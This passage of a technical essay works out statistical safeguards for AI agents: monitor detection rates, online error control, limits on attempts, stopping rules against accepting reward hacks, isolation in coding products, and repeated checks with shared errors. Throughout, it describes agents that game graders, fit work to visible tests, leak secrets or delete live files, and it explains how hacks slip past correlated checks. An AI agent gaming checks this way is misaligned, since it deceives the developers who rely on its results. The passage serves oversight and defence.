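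This conflicts with Sadhuka and colleagues' results, in which a nearly identical threshold monitor caught only 36% of failures on the document questions, while E-valuator caught 78%. The two papers used different verifiers, and a fixed threshold works well only if a single low score is informative. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor looks slower if it catches extra failures that develop late. The averaging can't be the whole explanation, because on one set of harmful outputs the simple monitors were faster and also caught more.

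Detection depended more on the verifier than on the statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when the outputs were similar to those the verifier was trained on. They caught fewer than 80% in conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers, where they used a general-purpose safety classifier. In mathematics, with false alarms limited to 30%, replacing the verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, cut detection from over 90% to about 50%.

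### An endless list of behaviors

New kinds of misbehavior keep turning up after a release, and the developer has to test each one without knowing how many will follow. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires all the p-values at once, but with online control of the false discovery rate, the developer can decide on each hypothesis as it arrives.

The original method is alpha investing. For a 5% limit, the developer starts with a budget of 0.0475. Before each test, they choose a level *a*. If the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, they pay *a*/(1 − *a*) from the budget, and they can't choose a level that they couldn't afford to pay for. If it does reject, they pay nothing and gain 0.05. This guarantees that

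$$E[\text{false discoveries}] \le 0.05\,\big(E[\text{discoveries}] + 0.95\big)$$

This follows from how much each test deducts from the developer's budget. If a null hypothesis is true, the test deducts *a*/(1 − *a*) with probability 1 − *a*, so the average deduction is *a*, which is also the expected number of false discoveries from the test. The total deducted is therefore, on average, at least as large as the number of false discoveries, and it can't exceed the starting budget plus 0.05 for each discovery.

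Suppose the developer always risks a tenth of the remaining budget. The first test is run at a level of about 0.5%. After ten tests with no discovery, the level falls to 0.17%, and after 50 it is about 0.002%, which hardly any evidence is strong enough to meet. A discovery after the tenth test would raise it to about 0.7%. A developer who tests every vague report may therefore be unable to confirm a serious one later, so they should test the most plausible and most harmful behaviors first.

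The reward for discoveries has the same weakness as Benjamini–Hochberg, since confirming behaviors that everyone already knows about makes it easier for doubtful ones to pass later. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than a limit on the false discovery rate, because it compares two averages instead of averaging the proportion of discoveries that are false. And each p-value has to be valid given all the earlier results, so the developer needs new attempts for each test.

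### What breaks the guarantees

An e-process allows any stopping rule, but it still assumes that the null hypothesis describes every attempt. If a developer updates the model during the test, a pass may rest mostly on attempts by the old version. The test can also be very slow to detect that an update made the model more dangerous. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.5% of its first 1,000 attempts, and an update then raises the rate to 5%. By the update, the evidence in the worked example has typically fallen to about five in a quadrillion, and it takes nearly 900 more attempts to reach 20. Dividing the stake equally over 1,000 possible starting times reduces the delay to about 260 attempts. Zhou and colleagues' auditor uses a similar method. A change in users can have the same effect as an update if the new users bring riskier tasks.

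Methods that learn a threshold from past attempts work only if the new attempts resemble the past ones, including in length. Suppose a safe attempt has a 0.5% chance at each step of a score low enough to trigger an alarm. Over ten steps, the false-alarm rate is 4.9%. If users start giving the agent tasks that take 50 steps, the rate rises to 22%, although neither the agent nor the verifier has changed.

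Judge errors do more damage the longer a test runs. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of clean attempts, the evidence against a perfectly safe agent grows on average, and a test with no end will eventually reject the claim that the agent stays within its 1% limit. The evaluator could raise the limit to about 4% to cover both the false flags and the permitted misbehavior, but would then need a good estimate of the judge's error rate. Missed cases distort a test for safety in the opposite direction. If the judge catches only half of the misbehavior, an agent with a true rate of 1.5% appears to have a rate of 0.75%, and with enough attempts it will almost certainly pass.

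## Choosing how many attempts to allow

Once a developer has estimated how often an agent misbehaves, they can work out how many attempts to allow. The calculation depends on whether every attempt takes effect or only the one the developer accepts.

### When every attempt takes effect

If each attempt can send email or change live files, the developer has to limit the any-of-N rate. Suppose they tolerate a rate of at most *δ*. For independent attempts with a per-attempt rate *p*, solving 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≤ *δ* for *N* gives

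$$N \le \frac{\ln(1-\delta)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\delta}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.1% and *δ* = 1%, the developer can allow ten attempts. The simpler limit *δ*/*p* is safe even if the attempts depend on one another, because the any-of-N rate can't exceed *Np*. When *δ* is small, it allows almost as many attempts as the limit for independent attempts, but at *δ* = 50% it allows 500 instead of 692.

If *p* is an average over tasks, the guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose *p* is 0.1% because the agent misbehaves on 1% of attempts at a tenth of its tasks and never on the rest. A single attempt at one of the risky tasks then carries the full 1% chance of misbehavior that the developer allowed. A developer who can recognize those tasks in advance should set a separate limit on attempts at them.

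For harms that add up, the developer can compare costs and benefits instead. If a misbehavior costs $5,000 on average and *p* is 0.1%, an attempt is worth running only if its expected benefit is more than $5. The expected cost is the same for every attempt at a task, but the expected benefit falls with each failure.

### Why a late pass is suspicious

Now suppose that the attempts run in isolation and the developer accepts the first one that passes the grader. The quantity to limit is then the chance of accepting a hack. If each attempt is a hack with probability *h* and every hack passes,

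$$P(\text{accepting a hack}) = h \times \text{average number of attempts run}$$

because each attempt that runs adds *h* to the total. The developer doesn't need to know how often the agent passes honestly. If *h* is 1% and the agent makes five attempts per task on average, the developer will accept a hack on 5% of tasks.

The risk is concentrated in tasks that take many attempts. In the earlier example, half the tasks are easy, with an honest pass rate of 20%, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1%. In both groups, 1% of attempts are hacks. An attempt fails 79% of the time on an easy task and 98.9% of the time on a hard one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the task is hard by 0.989/0.79, or about 1.25. After 20 failures, the odds that the task is hard are 89 to 1.

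| First pass on attempt | Chance the task is hard, before this attempt | Chance of an honest pass on this attempt | Chance that the pass is a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 71% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10 | 88% | 2.4% | 29% |
| 15 | 96% | 0.9% | 52% |
| 21 | 99% | 0.3% | 76% |

A pass on the 21st attempt is more likely to be a hack than a pass on the first, because an honest pass has become much less likely while the agent's chance of hacking hasn't increased. If 21 attempts run in parallel and exactly one passes, there is also a 76% chance that it is a hack.

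The same argument works for any spread of difficulty, not just for two groups of tasks. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *More Bang for the Buck*. If *f*(*s*) is the distribution of pass rates over all tasks, the distribution among tasks the agent has failed *n* times is proportional to *f*(*s*)(1 − *s*)^*n*. They analyzed 250 runs of a coding agent on each of 266 real software issues, where an average attempt passed 14.4% of the time. If the pass rates follow a beta distribution that matches this average and their estimate of how concentrated the rates are near zero, an agent that has failed an issue ten times has a 1.1% chance of passing on the next attempt. With a hack rate of 1%, the next pass would be almost as likely to be a hack as an honest solution.

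### A stopping rule

Suppose an honest result is worth 1 to the developer and an accepted hack costs *L*. Let *s*ⱼ be the chance that the next attempt passes honestly after *j* failures. Leaving aside the cost of computation, the next attempt is worth running only if

$$s_j > hL, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{h}{h+s_j} < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the chance that a pass on the next attempt would be a hack. *s*ⱼ falls with every failure, so once an attempt isn't worth running, no later one is either, and the developer should give up on the task.

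If a hack does four times as much harm as an honest result does good, the developer should stop when the next pass would have more than a 20% chance of being a hack. In the example, a pass has a 19% chance of being a hack on the seventh attempt and a 22% chance on the eighth, so the developer should stop after seven failures. If the harm equals the benefit, the limit is 14 attempts. If the harm is eight times the benefit, the limit is two, and above about ten times, the developer shouldn't use the agent for these tasks.

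| Maximum attempts | Honest results | Hacks accepted | Average attempts run | Value per task, *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 38.8% | 5.3% | 5.3 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 48.1% | 11.4% | 11.4 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 50.7% | 32.8% | 32.8 | −0.81 |

With the same cost ratio of four, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown.

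In this simple case, the stopping rule is a limit of seven attempts per task. The developer can stop at the first pass, so the average task takes 5.3 attempts. Always running seven and picking a pass at random would give the same results but use more attempts. If hacks score highest, picking the highest-scoring pass would be worse, raising the share of tasks with an accepted hack from 5.3% to 6.8%.

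The rule works much better when the developer has other evidence of a task's difficulty. A developer who could tell easy tasks from hard ones would keep trying the easy ones until an attempt passed and skip the hard ones, raising the value per task from 0.18 to 0.38. Past results on similar tasks could provide part of this gain.

A developer can also keep going after the seventh attempt but have a person review any later pass. With up to 20 attempts, about 15 tasks in 100 would need a review. About nine of those passes would be honest and six would be hacks.

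In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested stopping at the first passing attempt on programming contest problems, using the public tests as the grader. With a fixed budget for each problem, stopping early gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget, while using 5% to 25% less. When Iyengar moved the savings to unsolved problems, the success rate rose by an average of 0.56 percentage points. But passes on those problems are also the most likely to be hacks, so a developer worried about hacks may prefer to keep the savings.

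### Taking tasks in turn

A developer with many tasks can give each one a single attempt, then start a second round with those that failed. Meir and colleagues prove that, for a given number of independent attempts, this solves more tasks than persisting with one task until it passes. Solving 20% of the software issues took 536 attempts in rounds, compared with 13,044 when the agent had to finish one issue before starting the next. Few developers would persist that long with one issue, so the saving would be smaller compared with a sensible limit on attempts per issue.

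Fewer attempts also mean fewer hacks. At a hack rate of 1%, 536 attempts would contain about five. But rounds don't help if the developer continues until every task has passed. In a simulation with multiple-choice questions, Meir and colleagues used a grader that accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. After an average of five attempts per question, both methods yielded correct answers to 63.1% of the questions. With a perfect grader, the rounds would have reached 87.0%.

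### Dividing up a risk allowance

A company may want to limit its total risk over many tasks, users or months. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance that its agents leak a password at least once in a year, and each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking one. The company can then allow *δ*/*p* = 5,000 attempts that year, which it could divide among three teams as 3,000, 1,500 and 500. If some tasks are riskier than others, the company has to add up *p* for every attempt and keep the total at or below 5%.

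This resembles alpha spending, in which a researcher divides a 5% false-positive rate over several looks at the data. In both cases, the sum of the separate risks is an upper limit on the total risk, and the shares don't have to be equal. The timing is more flexible with agents, because a team can use its attempts whenever it likes as long as the rate per attempt stays the same and the total stays within the allowance, whereas a researcher must not schedule an extra look because the results seem promising.

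An equal split is rarely best. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 20 first attempts at different tasks produce two honest results on average. Allowing up to 20 attempts at a single task produces only 0.48 and uses 11.4 attempts' worth of the allowance.

The company also has to avoid renewing the allowance too often. If it allows a 1% risk each month and starts afresh after every clean month, the risk over a year is 11.4%.

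The error limit for a long task can also be divided among its steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider a chain of *n* steps in which an undetected error at any step ruins the final result. If the error rate of each accepted step is at most *δ*/*n*, the chance of ruining the result is at most *δ*. For 100 steps and a 5% limit, each accepted step can have an error rate of at most 0.05%.

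One important difference from alpha spending is that the company can only estimate *p*. If the true rate is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the same 5,000 attempts carry a 39% chance of a leak. The company can't rely on experience to reveal the mistake, because even at the higher rate there is a 61% chance of a year without a leak. To show in advance that the rate is at most one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 test attempts without a leak.

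Even a good estimate of the error rates can go out of date when a developer changes the model. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a standard set of tests ranged from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes pass the tests. After an upgrade, the developer therefore has to measure the rates again and reset the number of attempts allowed, even if the grader is the same.

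### What each safeguard changes

Reducing the number of attempts is only one way to reduce risk. The following figures use the same mix of easy and hard tasks, with the developer accepting the first pass:

| Policy | Hacks accepted | Honest results |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 attempts | 11.4% | 48.1% |
| Up to 7 attempts | 5.3% | 38.8% |
| Up to 20 attempts, with the hack rate halved to 0.5% | 5.9% | 49.2% |
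| Up to 20 attempts, with a held-out check that rejects 80% of hacks | 2.4% | 49.9% |

Allowing fewer attempts reduces the number of hacks, but also the number of honest results. Halving the hack rate, for example by clarifying the instructions or hiding the grader's files, prevents nearly as many hacks as halving the number of attempts, without losing honest results. Lowering the hack rate also helps when every attempt takes effect, whereas checking finished results does not.

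The held-out check does best here because rejecting a hack gives the agent another chance at an honest solution. The table applies to a check that never rejects honest work and an agent that learns nothing from a rejection. If the agent could see which held-out tests it had failed, it could fit its work to them, as the agents in SpecBench did with the visible tests.

A check that rejects some honest work may not be worth using with a single attempt. In Iyengar's data on a software agent, 32.5% of single attempts solved the issue. After a model filtered out the attempts it rated doubtful, only 25.1% of issues had a correct solution. Iyengar's method for choosing a policy therefore used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two and a stricter one with four or more. These choices maximize the number of correct solutions and treat a wrong solution as no worse than none, so a developer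 worried about hacks should filter more strictly.

### Isolation in current products

If each attempt works on a separate copy of the files, only the accepted result can affect the live ones. Several coding products run parallel attempts this way. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) describes an option in OpenAI's Codex for making one to four attempts at a task, each in a container, a closed-off environment with its own copy of the files. The user compares the proposed changes and picks one. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a separate command that applies a task's changes to the user's own files. The limit of four applies to each request, so a user who dislikes all four results can ask for four more.

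Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a command that gives the same task to several models at once. Each model works in its own worktree, a separate folder with a copy of the project, and Cursor merges nothing until the user chooses a result. Anthropic also offers worktrees for parallel Claude Code sessions and says they isolate file edits.

A separate folder doesn't isolate anything outside it. Settings files often contain passwords and the addresses of other services, and some of Cursor's setup examples copy the project's settings file into each worktree. One of these examples then runs commands that change the structure of a database. If all the copies point to the same database, every attempt can change it, including attempts the user later discards. Cursor also advises against linking a worktree to dependencies in another folder, because this can cause problems in the main copy. A similar link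 led Claude Code to delete a developer's live files.

Cutting off the network closes some of these gaps. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs without network access by default. On the user's own computer, a sandbox also restricts what the agent can touch, usually to the current project. A separate policy determines when it must ask for approval.

Products also differ in who makes the choice. In Coder's *Best of N*, a user can ask for three, five or ten agents to work on the same task, and a parent agent combines their work into a final result. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* describes an open-source program that scores each candidate with tests, other automatic measures and a language model's rating, then merges the winner. The developer can end up with a hack if no person reviews the winner before the merge, even if the attempts are well isolated.

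### Repeated checking with regeneration

A developer can also reduce the share of bad results by checking each one several times. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a version called repeated checking with regeneration. A model generates a response, and *n* copies of a checking model each vote on whether it is acceptable. If at least *k* approve, the software releases the response. Otherwise the first model generates a new one, and the process repeats.

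Let *b* be the share of generated responses that are bad, and let *P*_b and *P*_g be the chances that a bad or a good response gets at least *k* votes. If one check costs *c* times as much as generating a response, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{b\,P_b}{b\,P_b+(1-b)\,P_g}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{1+nc}{b\,P_b+(1-b)\,P_g}$$

The failure rate is the share of released responses that are bad, and the cost is in multiples of generating one unchecked response.

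Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong 62% of the time. A single check approved 73% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checks per answer, the failure rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In the second task, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret. Six checks reduced the share of responses that revealed it from 22% to 3.2%. Each check cost more than writing a response, so by the formula the total cost was about 11 times that of an unchecked response.

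Watts and Sokol report that a response needed four of the six votes, but their formula gives their predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% only if three votes were enough. With four, it would give about 4% and 0.4%. The experimental results therefore seem to be for a threshold of three.

The formula treats all bad responses as equally likely to fool a check. A second estimate gives each sampled response its own approval rate, which allows for bad responses that are unusually convincing. On the mathematics problem, the simple formula implies that the failure rate falls tenfold for each additional 3.8 units of cost. With the second estimate, the same drop takes 9.9 units. Watts and Sokol extrapolate from the second estimate to a failure rate of one in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked response. A sample of 100 responses is too small to support that forecast. If one response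 in 1,000 were wrong in a way that fooled every check, the sample would have a 90% chance of including no such response, and the failure rate could never fall below about 0.26%.

They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the cost rises, provided that the response with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible responses is huge. For agents, this condition means that no hack can score higher on the checks than the best honest solution.

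Regeneration also adds attempts: releasing 1,000 responses on the mathematics task required generating 2,405. The extra attempts do no harm if rejected responses have no effect, but an agent acting on live systems would have, on average, 2.4 chances to do damage for each accepted result. Developers should therefore combine regeneration with isolation. They can reduce the number of checks by running them one after another and stopping as soon as the outcome of the vote is certain.

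### When checks share errors

Suppose that 5% of an agent's attempts are hacks, and that each of three checks passes 20% of hacks and 95% of honest attempts. The developer accepts a result only if it passes all three checks, and otherwise has the agent try again. If the checks' errors are independent, about 0.05% of accepted results are hacks, and the chance of accepting at least one hack over a chain of 100 such steps is 4.8%. In practice both figures are probably higher, because a hack that fools one check will often fool the next.

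Now suppose a tenth of the hacks pass every check and the rest pass each check one time in nine. Each check still passes 20% of hacks, so testing the checks one at a time would not distinguish this case from the previous one. But 0.6% of accepted results are now hacks, and the risk over 100 steps is 46%. Requiring ten checks instead of three raises the risk to 58%, because the additional checks reject honest work but never catch the hacks that pass every check.

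Zhao and colleagues' formulas can account for errors that the checks share if the developer measures the checks' combined error rate. The developer runs all the checks on a set of known hacks and counts how many hacks pass every check, instead of multiplying the checks' separate error rates.

The rule in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) for accepting a claim after a series of checks depends on the same point. If a false claim would pass a check with probability at most *q*, passing that check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q*. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to *δ*. With *q* = 20% and *δ* = 1%, the evidence must reach 100, so three passes seem to be enough, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. But each *q* has to hold for false claims that have already passed the earlier checks. In the example with shared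 errors, 56% of the hacks that pass the first check also pass the second, and 91% of those pass the third. The evidence after three passes is therefore only about 10, and more checks would hardly increase it.

Using different models as checkers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Iyengar also compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen model with the majority of nine such verdicts. On the mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more of the correct answers but proportionally even more of the wrong ones. As a result, the best achievable share of correct answers among those accepted fell for 61% of the problems. On the science questions,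 where the models' errors overlapped less, using the majority raised that share for 86% of the questions.
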